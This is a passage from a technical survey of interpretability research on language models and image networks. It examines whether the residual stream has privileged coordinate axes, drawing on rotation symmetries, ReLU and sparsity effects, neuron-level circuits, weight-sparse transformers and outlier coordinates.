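Virtual weights are products of this kind, so rotating the stream does not change the strength of the connection from "IN" to "utions". Interference weights are thus evidence about connections, and the doubt they raise does not depend on the choice of coordinates. Rotating the stream does move the subspace for counting characters, but the subspace still has six dimensions and contains a curve of the same shape.

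Some of these properties are unchanged by transformations much more general than rotations. Yao and his co-authors classify common measurements by which transformations leave them unchanged. The table compares rotations with arbitrary invertible linear maps, which can also stretch and shear the space.

| Property | After a rotation | After any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|
| Value of one coordinate | Changes | Changes |
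| Length of a vector, or distance between two | Stays the same | Changes |
| Angle between two vectors written to the stream | Stays the same | Changes |
| Number of dimensions that hold most of the variation | Stays the same | Changes |
| Dot product of a written vector and a reading vector | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Dimension of a subspace, or whether it contains another | Stays the same | Stays the same |

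The dot product in the table stays the same because reading vectors change in the opposite way to written ones. If a map doubles the first coordinate of every written vector, it has to halve the first coordinate of every reading vector. Written and reading vectors are therefore different kinds of object, even though a computer stores both as lists of *d* numbers. Yao and colleagues point out that researchers often treat them as the same, for instance by measuring the angle between a probe and a vector added to the stream to steer the model. Measuring that angle makes sense only after someone has chosen a definition of angle.

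The ordinary angle is a reasonable measure of similarity in the residual stream of a model with RMSNorm, because normalisation rules out stretching and shearing. It is a worse measure inside an attention head. A head uses only the dot products of queries and keys, so one can apply any invertible map to the queries and compensate in the keys. This preserves the dot products but can change the angles between keys. KeyDiff, which saves memory by deleting keys that are similar to others, measures similarity by angle, so it could delete the keys of different tokens in two models that compute the same function.

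### What the output probabilities leave open

The final layer raises the same problem for angles between concepts. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) treats a model as a function that turns a text into a vector λ, together with an unembedding vector γ for each token. A token's score is the dot product of λ and its γ. Replacing every γ with *A*γ and every λ with (*A*⁻¹)ᵀλ, where *A* is any invertible matrix, leaves all the scores the same. Adding the same vector to every γ shifts all the scores for a given text equally, so the probabilities after softmax don't change.

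Suppose that changing a word from masculine to feminine moves its unembedding vector by (1, 0), and that changing it from English to French moves it by (0, 1), at right angles to the first change. Applying a linear map *A* that keeps (1, 0) fixed and sends (0, 1) to (1, 1) reduces the angle to 45 degrees. For a text with λ = (2, 1), the feminine form's logit was 2 higher than the masculine form's, and the French form's was 1 higher than the English form's. To compensate for *A*, λ becomes (2, −1), which still gives differences of 2 × 1 − 1 × 0 = 2 for gender and 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1 for language. The model's next-token probabilities are unchanged, so training on them alone cannot determine which angle is right.

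Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove that if two models give the same probabilities on every text, their final representations can differ only by an invertible linear map. The ratio between the probabilities of any two tokens is the same in both models, and its logarithm is the dot product of the *d*-dimensional final representation λ with the difference between the tokens' unembedding vectors. Taking *d* pairs of tokens whose differences point in independent directions gives *d* linear equations, which determine one model's λ from the other's. The proof needs more than *d* tokens, and language models' vocabularies are usually much larger than that.

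The theorem covers only the last representation before the unembedding, and it assumes exactly equal probabilities, which separately trained models never reach. It matters in practice because it shows that two models can represent things this similarly and still differ in every coordinate, length and angle. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes a related "all-or-none" theorem by Marconato and colleagues. Under certain conditions, a linear property that holds in one model holds in every model with the same output probabilities. An example would be that the steps from singular to plural are parallel for all nouns. This theorem does not cover whether a particular coordinate tracks the plural.

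Park and colleagues propose a causal inner product to give angles a meaning that does not depend on *A*. An inner product is a rule for computing lengths and angles, and the ordinary dot product is one of many. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all the combinations. Changing English to French and changing English to Russian are not separable. A causal inner product is one that puts every pair of separable concepts at right angles.

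Finding it directly would take a great many concepts, so they estimate it from the vocabulary. They assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing whether it is French reveals nothing about whether it is feminine. This leads to the formula

⟨*a*, *b*⟩ = *a*ᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ *b*,

where Cov(γ) describes how the unembedding vectors vary across the vocabulary. If someone transforms the unembedding by *A*, the covariance changes in a way that cancels *A* exactly, so the new rule gives the same angles as before. It also provides a way to turn the vector that reads a concept into the vector that changes it, which the ordinary dot product does not do reliably.

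The rule isn't unique, because requiring separable concepts to be perpendicular leaves *d* numbers free. Park and his co-authors set them all to one for lack of a better principle. Their experiments on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model gave results that fit the meaning of the concepts. But *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the right angles appear practically everywhere, even between concepts that should not have them. The formula makes the unembedding vectors vary equally in all directions, and most pairs of directions in a high-dimensional space are already nearly perpendicular. A right angle between two concepts is therefore weak evidence that a model treats them as separate.

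A real transformer's architecture determines how much of this freedom it has. Most models normalise the stream just before the unembedding, which gives it a fixed length that a general *A* would not preserve. The model's design can therefore fix some of the angles that the output probabilities leave undetermined. Neither the probabilities nor the design distinguishes one native axis from another, except through the gains that the model may store along the axes.

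### Directions defined by the output

The unembedding rotates along with the stream, so it can serve as a reference that does not depend on coordinates. A rotation does not change how far a vector points towards a given token's unembedding vector. Two recent projects, both unreviewed work by a single author, build on this.

In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Nelson Guda removes the part of the stream that lies along the unembedding vector of the token the model is about to predict. He then sorts the remaining directions by how much the stream varies along them across a set of prompts. He calls the directions with the most variation D, the next group S, and the rest F. D usually has only a handful of directions, while F contains over 99% of the dimensions in nearly every model. He applied this method to 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters.

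D had about four effective dimensions in the instruction-tuned models on a set of 224 short questions, whatever the stream's width. The corresponding figure was 13.6 on a more varied set, and Guda traced the difference to the number of distinct items in the prompts. Longer or more cluttered wording had little effect. The count of four may therefore depend as much on the questions as on the models.

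Guda also found that the predicted token's direction lies 84 to 87 degrees from the main directions of variation. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions are typically within about a degree of perpendicular, so these angles are not very striking. His comparison with ordinary sorting by variation, without the anchor, is better evidence. He measured how tightly folded the cloud of stream vectors was in each group of directions, and the groups differed more with the anchor than without it. On the most varied prompts, the unanchored version recovered only 46% of the effect.

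He then scrambled each group of directions with a fixed random rotation at every step while the models wrote text. Scrambling D usually changed the output by the first or second token, and it changed the kind of response in 42.3% of cases. Scrambling S changed the output several tokens later and changed the kind of response in 8.8% of cases. Scrambling a random 12-dimensional subspace first changed the output after about 23 tokens. But D contains far more of the variation than a random subspace, so scrambling it moves the stream much further. The predicted direction is also nearly perpendicular to the main directions of variation, so removing it first can change those directions only slightly. These results show that the directions with the most variation strongly affect the output, but they don't clearly show that the anchor does.

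Oskin's experiment with the unembedding has a tighter control. In his 12-layer models, the vectors that attention adds to the stream hardly move the scores towards the final answer. Rotating the values that attention averages by 10 degrees towards the unembedding raised the loss 64 times as much as rotating them 10 degrees in a random direction. When each position kept its own rotated value instead of averaging it with others, the two rotations did about equal damage. He concludes that the model keeps the values it mixes between positions away from the unembedding so that the predictions at different positions do not blur together. At 40 degrees the ratio fell to 16, since a rotation that large damages the model in any direction. Only five of the nine models he trained converged, but the result shows that a direction's relation to the output can affect how well the model works.

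He also found that the directions representing concepts turn together by about 29 degrees from each layer to the next. The coordinate axes stay fixed, since each block adds to the same list of numbers. If this happens in larger models too, a coordinate that tracks a concept at one depth may track it much less a few layers later in the same model.

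## Element-wise nonlinearities and sparse weights, which do fix a basis

Rotating the residual stream changes nothing because the blocks read from it and write to it only through matrices, which can compensate for the rotation. Elsewhere in a transformer, a function acts on each number separately, and no matrix can compensate for a rotation there. Some training methods also treat each number separately, and one of them produces transformers in which people can interpret individual stream coordinates.

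### A function that acts on one number at a time

ReLU, which many MLPs use as their nonlinearity, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves all others unchanged. It does not commute with rotation. If two neurons receive the inputs (1, −1), applying ReLU gives (1, 0), and then rotating by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71). Rotating first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged.

The next matrix can't always undo the effect of rotating vectors before ReLU. Without the rotation, ReLU leaves (0, 2) and (1, 1) unchanged, so later layers can respond to them differently. After the 45-degree rotation they are (−1.41, 1.41) and (0, 1.41), and ReLU turns both into (0, 1.41), so no later matrix can separate them.

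This is why the architecture privileges the basis of MLP neurons but not that of the stream. A rotation of the stream never reaches the function *g*. A rotation of the neurons would have to come between the reading matrix *A* and *g*, and the writing matrix *B* could not always recover what *g* would have produced without it.

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which invertible linear maps, applied before a nonlinear function, can be undone by a matrix applied after it. For ReLU, they are the maps that reorder the neurons and multiply each one by a positive number. Doubling an input to ReLU doubles its output, but flipping the sign of 3 gives an output of 0 instead of −3. The sigmoid function allows only reordering. Without a nonlinear function, every invertible map is allowed. So these maps can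 turn neuron 17 of a ReLU network into neuron 904 of an equivalent network, but never into a mixture of neurons.

Godfrey and his co-authors checked this on a small image classifier. They transformed the inputs to one ReLU layer, froze everything up to that point, and retrained the later layers for 50 passes through the data. Accuracy fell much less when the transformation was a random reordering and rescaling than when it was a random rotation.

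### Privileged neurons that respond to several features

If a feature has its own neuron, the nonlinear function can act on that feature alone, which creates pressure during training for features to align with neurons. Elhage and colleagues describe superposition as an opposing pressure.

Suppose that two neurons, with activities *a* and *b*, have to represent Korean text, chess notation and recipes. Three neurons in a later layer can still recover all three features:

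| Feature present | (*a*, *b*) | ReLU(*a* − *b*) | ReLU(*b* − *a*) | ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean text | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Chess notation | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recipe | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first neuron responds to both Korean text and recipes, which are unrelated, so researchers would call it polysemantic. The arrangement fails when Korean text and chess notation appear together, because the neurons then activate as they do for a recipe. If that rarely happens, the network can represent an extra feature with few errors. The neuron's axis is privileged and later layers depend on it, but the axis doesn't correspond to a single feature.

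### Rotating the units of image networks

Researchers disagreed about whether single units in image networks carry meaning well before they asked about the residual stream. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, studied handwritten-digit classifiers and AlexNet, which classifies photographs. They found that the images that most activated a given unit usually had something in common, such as a rounded stroke at the bottom of the digit. The images that most activated a random mixture of units had just as much in common. They concluded that meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole and not in individual units.

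In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced this visual judgement with a count. They assembled images in which people had labelled colours, textures, materials, objects and object parts, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit, they marked the image regions where its activity was in its top 0.5%, and compared those regions with the ones carrying each label. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap between the two sets of regions was more than 4% of their union. A layer's score was the number of different concepts its units detected.

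Bau and colleagues then rotated the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer at random, and the score fell by 80%. Smaller rotations lowered it by less. The rotation loses no information, and a network can also learn from the rotated version. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), retraining AlexNet's upper layers improved its accuracy by a similar amount whether or not their input was rotated. They repeated the rotation ten times on networks trained to recognise scenes and objects, and the number of detectors again fell.

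The two results are compatible because they measure different things. A network that places similar images close together will tend to have similar images at the far end of any direction, so the top few images will look coherent whichever direction someone picks. Bau's test checks whether the regions where a unit is highly active, over a whole dataset, match one labelled concept. After the rotation, the number of concepts with a detector fell to a fifth of the original, so random directions do match some concepts, as Szegedy and colleagues would expect, but far fewer. The test would miss a unit that tracks something outside its list of labels.

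If the nonlinear function makes the units special, removing it should remove their advantage. Godfrey and colleagues tested this on ResNet-50, an image network whose blocks add their outputs to a running sum much as a transformer's do. Unlike a transformer, ResNet-50 applies ReLU to the sum after each block. Rotating the units lowered the number of interpretable ones in the ordinary network, but not in a version trained without that ReLU. In ConvNeXt, a newer design with no nonlinear function at that point, rotation raised the number.

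These two networks are the closest analogue to a transformer's residual stream among image models, and they behave as the symmetry argument predicts. But they had far fewer interpretable units than the ordinary ResNet-50 in any basis, so a rotation had fewer to remove.

A nonlinear function doesn't guarantee that individual units align with concepts. Bau and colleagues found that adding batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activity during training, gave AlexNet far fewer concept detectors, even though its accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%. They suspect that evening out the scales makes it easier for the network to rotate its representation.

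### Circuits made of MLP neurons

Many neurons in language models are polysemantic, so researchers have largely turned to sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions drawn from a large learned set. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that this move was premature and that earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons. Those comparisons used the output of the MLP block as the "neuron" baseline, which is expressed in the stream's coordinates, instead of the activations of the neurons themselves, which are in the privileged basis.

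Arora and colleagues compared activities with outputs on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Given "The parents", the model should score "are" above "is", and given "The parent", the reverse. Harder versions put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". The researchers measured the difference between the scores of the right and wrong verb forms. For each of four sentence patterns, they chose units using 300 pairs of sentences and tested the choice on 40 other pairs.

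A circuit here is a small set of units that is supposed to produce the behaviour. To test one, the researchers froze every other unit at its average activity and measured what fraction of the score difference remained. They call this fraction faithfulness, and a perfect circuit scores 1. They also froze only the circuit and measured the same fraction. If the circuit is complete, the score difference should disappear, so a perfect circuit scores 0 on this second test.

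There are too many possible sets of neurons to test them all, so the method estimates each neuron's contribution. The usual estimate, Integrated Gradients, moves a neuron's activity in steps from its value on the altered sentence to its value on the original one. It averages the slope of the score difference over these steps and multiplies the average by the total change in activity. Ten steps take ten backward passes, and the result can be noisy.

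Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, a method that needs only one pass. RelP fixes the nonlinear parts of the model at their values on the current input. These include the divisor in RMSNorm, the attention weights, and one factor in SiLU, the nonlinear function that Llama uses. SiLU multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. For an input of 2, this number is 0.88, so the output is 1.76. The true slope there is 1.09, and multiplying it by the input gives a contribution of 2.18, which is more than the output. If the factor stays fixed at 0.88, the contribution equals the output. Where the model multiplies two varying quantities, RelP halves the slope to avoid counting the product twice. The total credit then stays the same from layer to layer. The researchers used this simplified model only to choose neurons, and tested the circuits in the original model.

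Even with Integrated Gradients, circuits made of neuron activities were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made of MLP outputs. Llama has only 3.5 times as many neurons per layer as stream coordinates, so having more units to choose from can't explain the gap. With RelP, about 200 neurons, counted separately at each token position, were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. That matched the sparse autoencoders, which had eight times as many features as the stream has coordinates. Neurons also have the advantage of being part of the model, whereas an autoencoder only approximates the activations.

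The results were similar when the researchers chose neurons without using the altered sentences. The number of connections was harder to reduce. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, they needed around 100,000 connections to keep faithfulness above 80%.

They also examined how the chat version of the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" An automatic search found 257 important neurons. The researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. Changing a group's activity altered the model's top answer for five of the six groups. When they suppressed the Texas group, for example, the model named the capital of a different state. Across 50 such questions, adjusting a single neuron in layer 23 changed most answers from the capital to the state.

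These experiments show that the model uses particular neurons in specific ways, but not that each neuron has one meaning. One neuron in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the group for saying "Austin" responds to words ending in "un". The 23 neurons are also a hand-picked minority, and the researchers left 12 others out of their circuits. They concede that a reasonably full circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that better ways to group and describe neurons are needed.

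### Whether hard tasks make single units match

If the nonlinear function makes single neurons important, separately trained networks might develop the same ones. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) proves that they must under certain conditions. It calls two networks weakly aligned at a layer if a linear map plus a constant converts one network's activity into the other's, and strongly aligned if each unit in one matches a single unit in the other, apart from scale. A rotation preserves weak alignment but generally destroys strong alignment. By the paper's first theorem, if two networks are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers, every unit that the task uses at the earlier layer has a match in the other network.

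The proof for ReLU depends on where its output bends. ReLU(*x* − 1) stays at zero until *x* reaches 1 and then rises, while ReLU(*x* − 2) starts to rise at 2. Scaling either output or adding a constant does not move the bend. In a layer with many inputs, a unit's output bends along the whole surface where its input is zero, and a unit from a rotated basis would bend along a different surface. If the next layers of two networks agree up to a linear map and a constant, they must bend in the same places, so the units that cause the bends must match. A unit counts as used only if the task's inputs fall on both sides of its bend and the next layer gives its output some weight.

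The theorem also gives a minimum for how many of a layer's units must match. If a network of this design needs at least *m* used units to solve the task to a given loss, and the layer has *d* units, then at least a fraction *m*/*d* of the layer's units match. For example, if the layer has 1,000 units and the task can't be solved with fewer than 600, at least 60% of the layer's units have a counterpart. Harder tasks need more units, so more of them must match.

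Other theorems in the paper remove the need to assume weak alignment at every layer. If two networks agree up to a linear map at the last layer, they also agree in this way at the earlier layers, provided that the networks have no redundant units and their weights avoid a set of exceptional values. Weights drawn at random from a smooth distribution would avoid that set with probability one, but trained weights are not drawn this way. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason why training would favour the exceptional values, but leave the question open.

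How far this applies to real networks depends on *m*, which they do not measure. They infer that it is often a sizable fraction of the layer's width, partly because larger language models keep reaching lower loss. Measurements on small image networks suggest a partial match. Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one trained network to the later layers of another and allowed the connection only to reorder and rescale units. Accuracy fell by less than 10% at all but one layer. An unrestricted linear connection did better, nearly matching the original accuracy, so the units of the two networks were not simply reordered copies of each other.

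Yamins and Nayebi extend the strong result to a transformer's MLP and attention blocks, but not to its residual stream. An MLP neuron's response bends where the stream is perpendicular to the neuron's reading vector (or, if the neuron has a constant term, at a fixed distance along it). Rotating the model turns the stream and the reading vectors together, so every neuron still bends on the same texts. The bends therefore fix the reading vectors relative to the stream, but do not pick out the native axes. The theory predicts that the streams of two transformers will agree up to a linear map, but their coordinates need not match one by one. Yamins and Nayebi use this to explain why Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), who compared stream coordinates, found no good evidence of privileged axes in transformers that classify images. The small but consistent agreement that de Varda and colleagues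 found in language models would then need another cause, such as an optimiser that scales each coordinate separately.

### Training objectives that depend on the axes

The training objective can also single out the axes, even when the architecture does not, for example by penalizing the L1 norm of a vector, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Rotating the vector (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which raises its L1 norm from 1 to 1.41 but leaves its ordinary length, or L2 norm, at 1.

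The effect is stronger in a larger space. A vector of length one that is spread evenly over 1,280 coordinates has an L1 norm of 35.8, compared with 1 for a vector along an axis. Even turning (1, 0) by only 10 degrees raises its L1 norm to 1.16. Two models that differ by a rotation still make the same predictions, but training favors the one with the lower L1 penalty, so the second step of the symmetry argument is false.

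Most language models are trained with weight decay, which also penalises the weights themselves. But the penalty depends on the sum of their squares, which a rotation leaves unchanged in every matrix. Weight decay therefore violates the second step without favouring any axis.

Some older transformers apply dropout to the residual stream. At each training step, they set a random selection of the coordinates to zero and scale up the rest to compensate. This acts on one coordinate at a time, so it privileges the native basis, but it does not obviously encourage features to line up with that basis. With a dropout rate of 10%, a feature that lies along a single coordinate disappears one time in ten. If the same feature is spread evenly over 1,280 coordinates, it loses close to a tenth of its strength every time, and the rescaling almost exactly restores it. The random variation in its strength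 is then about 1%, compared with 33% for the feature on one coordinate. A model that has to be reliable under dropout would do better to spread out its important features, so a privileged basis can push features away from its axes.

Bau and colleagues found that removing dropout from AlexNet left it with fewer object detectors and more texture detectors. However, the dropout was in the network's final layers, and they measured units in an earlier layer, so the result is weak evidence about a residual stream.

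### Transformers with mostly zero weights

Most transformers normalise the residual stream before reading it, so a model could lower an L1 penalty on the stream by shrinking the whole stream while leaving its features mixed. Limiting the number of nonzero weights prevents this, because shrinking a weight does not remove it from the count. A random rotation of the stream greatly increases the count. A neuron that reads from a single coordinate has one nonzero reading weight before the rotation and one for every coordinate after it.

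At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code under such a limit. After every optimiser step, they kept only the largest entries in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They tightened the limit as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, including the weights of the token embeddings. They also allowed only about one in four neurons, and about one in four of the numbers that blocks read and write, to be active at once. They did not limit how many of the stream's own coordinates could be active.

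In these models, a neuron can read from or write to only a few stream coordinates, which the paper calls residual channels. Spreading a concept over many coordinates would leave fewer nonzero weights for other computations, so it is reasonable to treat a coordinate as a unit of the computation. Gao and colleagues describe a model as a network of nodes. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a single stream coordinate at the point where a block reads or writes it. Each nonzero weight is an edge between two nodes.

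They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes, or circuit, that could do it well with all other nodes frozen at their average values. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on the training data. Freezing the nodes in a circuit and leaving the rest of the model running severely damaged performance, so those nodes were necessary for the task.

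The comparison measures how compact a circuit is in the native basis. A dense model might do the same task with a few directions that don't lie along the axes and still appear to need a large circuit. Part of the 16-fold gap may therefore come from the sparse model's better alignment with the axes rather than from a simpler computation.

One circuit shows how individual coordinates can work. When the model reaches the end of a Python list, it must write one closing bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list.

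1. The embedding of an opening bracket writes to stream coordinates 759, 826 and 1711.
2. An attention head in layer 2 adds these up, which tells it where the opening brackets are. It attends almost equally to all earlier positions, so it computes the average over the text so far, and writes this to coordinate 1249. The value there represents how deeply the list is nested.
3. A head in layer 4 reads coordinate 1249 and compares it with a threshold. If the value is high enough, the head writes to coordinate 1079, which makes the model predict two closing brackets.

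Because the model takes an average, the signal should weaken as the text gets longer. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, which is less than one bracket among 10. As expected, the full model failed to close long nested lists correctly, and its failures tracked the value of coordinate 1249. An unmatched opening bracket in a comment before the list also made it close a flat list twice. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists, so they may use a similar method, though that doesn't mean they store the depth in one coordinate.

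In the terms used for ordinary models, coordinate 1249 has content, and the model uses it on its own. Concepts and coordinates don't match one-to-one, however, since the opening bracket occupies three coordinates. The nodes in this circuit also have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the simplified description leaves out some attention channels and 48 MLP neurons. In more complex tasks, concepts were often spread over several nodes that also did other things. Some nodes in the circuit for quotation marks kept a single meaning across all the training data, but others did not.

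Gao and colleagues also tried to apply the method to an existing dense model by training a sparse model alongside it, with linear maps that translate between the two models' activations. One stream coordinate in the sparse model recorded whether a string had opened with a single or a double quotation mark. The researchers gave both models a double-quoted string, set this coordinate to its value for a single-quoted string, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. The translated change may involve every coordinate of the dense model. The experiment therefore suggests that the dense model has a direction for the type of quotation mark, but that only the sparse model's training favored representing it with a single coordinate.

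Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. For a model of fixed size, making the weights sparser makes the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. Making the model larger improves this trade-off, but the researchers had not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect the method to produce a model that competes with the best dense ones.

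A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines single weights rather than nodes in one of OpenAI's sparse models, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, unlike in the dense models. This is a demanding test of the basis because a weight that connects a neuron to the stream belongs to one coordinate, and rotating the stream would replace it with a mixture of many weights.

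## Coordinates with unusually large values

In large language models, a few coordinates of the residual stream have much larger values than the rest. If nothing distinguished one coordinate from another, their values would all be similar. Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, encountered these large values while trying to run models with 8-bit numbers. The values were up to 20 times larger than the others, which made the rounding inaccurate.

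A coordinate counted as an outlier if its values reached a magnitude of at least 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and at 6% or more of the positions. By this rule, a model with 6.7 billion parameters had about 150,000 outlying values in a text of 2,048 tokens, all in the same six coordinates. Slightly smaller models had outlying values in 65% of layers and at 35% of positions, and at 6.7 billion parameters these figures jumped to 100% and 75%. The change looks gradual when the models are ordered by how well they predict text instead of by size. Almost every outlier coordinate was either always positive or always negative.

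Features that point in random directions would not produce such values. As Elhage and colleagues noted when discussing the finding in 2023, each feature should put about 1/√*d* of its size on every coordinate, where *d* is the number of coordinates. In a stream with 1,280 coordinates, a feature would need a size of about 720 to put 20 on one of them, and it would put values of around 20 on most of the others too. Its values would vary by chance, but the largest would typically be only about 3.5 times their root mean square.

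### The kurtosis test

Counting values above 6 depends on a threshold that somebody chose. Elhage and colleagues wanted a measure without one, and settled on kurtosis. For a single token, with stream entries *x*₁ to *x*_*d* and mean *m*, it is

average of (*x*ᵢ − *m*)⁴ ÷ [average of (*x*ᵢ − *m*)²]².

Kurtosis weights extreme entries heavily because it raises each entry's deviation from the mean to the fourth power. A Gaussian distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and distributions with heavier tails have higher values.

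If the residual stream has no privileged basis, its entries should have a kurtosis of about 3, the value for a Gaussian distribution. The standard way to generate a random direction is to draw *d* independent Gaussian numbers and rescale the list to length one, which works because their joint distribution is the same after any rotation. The entries of a random direction therefore look like Gaussian samples. The stream is a sum of features, each a random direction multiplied by a strength, and sums of Gaussian numbers are also Gaussian.

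Suppose a vector has 1,279 entries of plus or minus 1, in roughly equal numbers, and one entry of 20. The average square is (1,279 + 400)/1,280 = 1.31, and the average fourth power is (1,279 + 160,000)/1,280 = 126. The mean is close enough to zero to ignore, so the kurtosis is 126/1.31², or about 73. A random rotation keeps the vector's length at 41 but spreads it over all the coordinates, with typical entries of about 1.1 and a largest entry of about 4. The kurtosis falls to about 3. With this many coordinates, different random rotations would rarely give a kurtosis that differs from 3 by more than a few tenths, so a value of 73 is not due to chance.

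However, a kurtosis of 3 does not show that the basis is unprivileged. If every coordinate had its own feature, and the strengths of those features at each token followed a Gaussian distribution, the kurtosis would still be 3 even though the features were perfectly aligned with the basis. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge this gap but think it is unlikely to matter because they expect most features to be absent most of the time. The test also does not detect large values along directions that mix coordinates. The rotated vector in the example still extends 20 units along one direction, but that direction is no longer an axis.

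Nor does a high kurtosis imply meaning, since a coordinate that stayed at 20 for every token would also produce one.

### Searching for the cause

Elhage and colleagues looked for the cause of these large values in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 stream coordinates. They ran it on 128 texts of 1,024 tokens each and counted the coordinates that ever exceeded 6 in absolute value. A typical layer had 20 to 60, and the number grew with depth. The kurtosis was far above 3 but fell to almost exactly 3 when they randomly rotated the same recorded values, so the heavy tails were specific to the model's original coordinate axes.

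The researchers first suspected LayerNorm, the one operation in the model that treats the stream's axes differently from other directions. They trained a model whose LayerNorm did not subtract the mean and used a single gain for all coordinates, which makes the operation the same in every rotated basis. This model predicted text equally well, and the distribution of its coordinate values had, if anything, heavier tails. LayerNorm may still influence outliers in other models, but they can arise even when it treats all directions alike.

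Rounding was another possible explanation. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding a small number to a large one can erase the small one. In a common 16-bit format, for example, numbers between 2,048 and 4,096 are 2 apart, so 2,048 + 0.5 comes out as 2,048. Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had suggested that a model might therefore keep large features in separate coordinates from small ones.

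If the trained model depended on this, rotating it should have made it perform worse, because rotation mixes large and small features in every coordinate. But its loss rose by much less than loss varies between models with different random starting weights. This left open whether rounding matters during training, when gradients also differ greatly in size.

To test this, they trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the blocks. In the first, every block applied the same rotation to what it wrote to the stream and reversed it when reading, so the blocks all worked in one basis while the stream used another. The second used an independent rotation for every read and every write, so no two blocks shared a basis. Both models reached the same loss as the ordinary model and had a stream kurtosis of almost exactly 3.

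The shared rotation gives the stronger evidence against rounding as the cause. The heavy tails were missing from the stream, where the model adds large and small features together and separating them would help. They reappeared, about as heavy as in the ordinary model, when the researchers reversed the rotation and looked at the vectors as the blocks received them. The outliers had followed the basis in which the model stores its weights. We would expect this if rounding plays no part, because in exact arithmetic the shared rotation cancels between every write and every read, so the stored weights go through the same training as they would without it.

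With independent rotations, the blocks received vectors with only slightly heavy tails, mainly in the early layers. Elhage and colleagues concluded that a single layer tends only weakly to produce outliers, and that large outliers develop when many layers share a basis and reinforce each other.

The remaining possible cause was the Adam optimiser, which rescales the update to each weight separately and so depends on the basis in which the weights are stored. The researchers considered this explanation provisional because they had reached it by elimination, and they acknowledged that an unidentified mechanism might be responsible. They also had not trained the same model with a different optimiser, the direct test that others have since carried out.

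### Switching off the outliers

Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, found that BERT and related models, which learn to fill in missing words, rely on their outlier coordinates. They looked for coordinates whose normalisation gain and added constant were both far from the average in most layers, and set these two numbers to zero in every layer. In the base version of BERT, this zeroed 48 of about 110 million weights, all at coordinates 308 and 381, and raised the loss from 2.30 to 4.53. Doing the same to two random coordinates gave an average loss of 2.31. In RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, the loss rose from 1.99 to 7.85, and the model began to fill gaps in a passage about the film *Ghostbusters* with words like "dinner".

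The size of the weights explains only part of the damage. When Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed the same number of weights in BERT but chose the largest ones, regardless of position, the loss rose to 3.42. They attribute the rest of the damage to the outliers appearing in the same position across layers. Disabling the outliers in only the last layer did little harm.

The model can also learn to perform tasks without these two coordinates. On a standard set of language tasks, disabling both after training the model on a task lowered its scores by 9 to 44 points. Disabling them before this training lowered its scores by at most 3 points.

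BERT, however, is a poor test of the symmetry argument. It normalises the stream itself after adding each block's output, so the gains multiply the running sum, and no neighbouring matrix can absorb them. Rotating the stream would turn each list of gains into a full matrix, which the architecture does not have. BERT's design therefore makes the native axes special, unlike that of GPT-style models, which normalise only the copy of the stream that a block reads. BERT's design still does not favour any particular axis. Two published copies of BERT-base, with the same configuration, have their outliers in different coordinates and with opposite signs.

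In GPT-2, which is of the second type, disabling one outlier coordinate raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, but disabling six multiplied the perplexity by more than 300. Dettmers and colleagues found that in bigger models of this type, zeroing at most seven outlier coordinates in the blocks' input vectors raised perplexity by 600 to 1,000% and lowered the average top attention weight from about 40% to 20%. Zeroing seven random coordinates raised perplexity by 0.1%.

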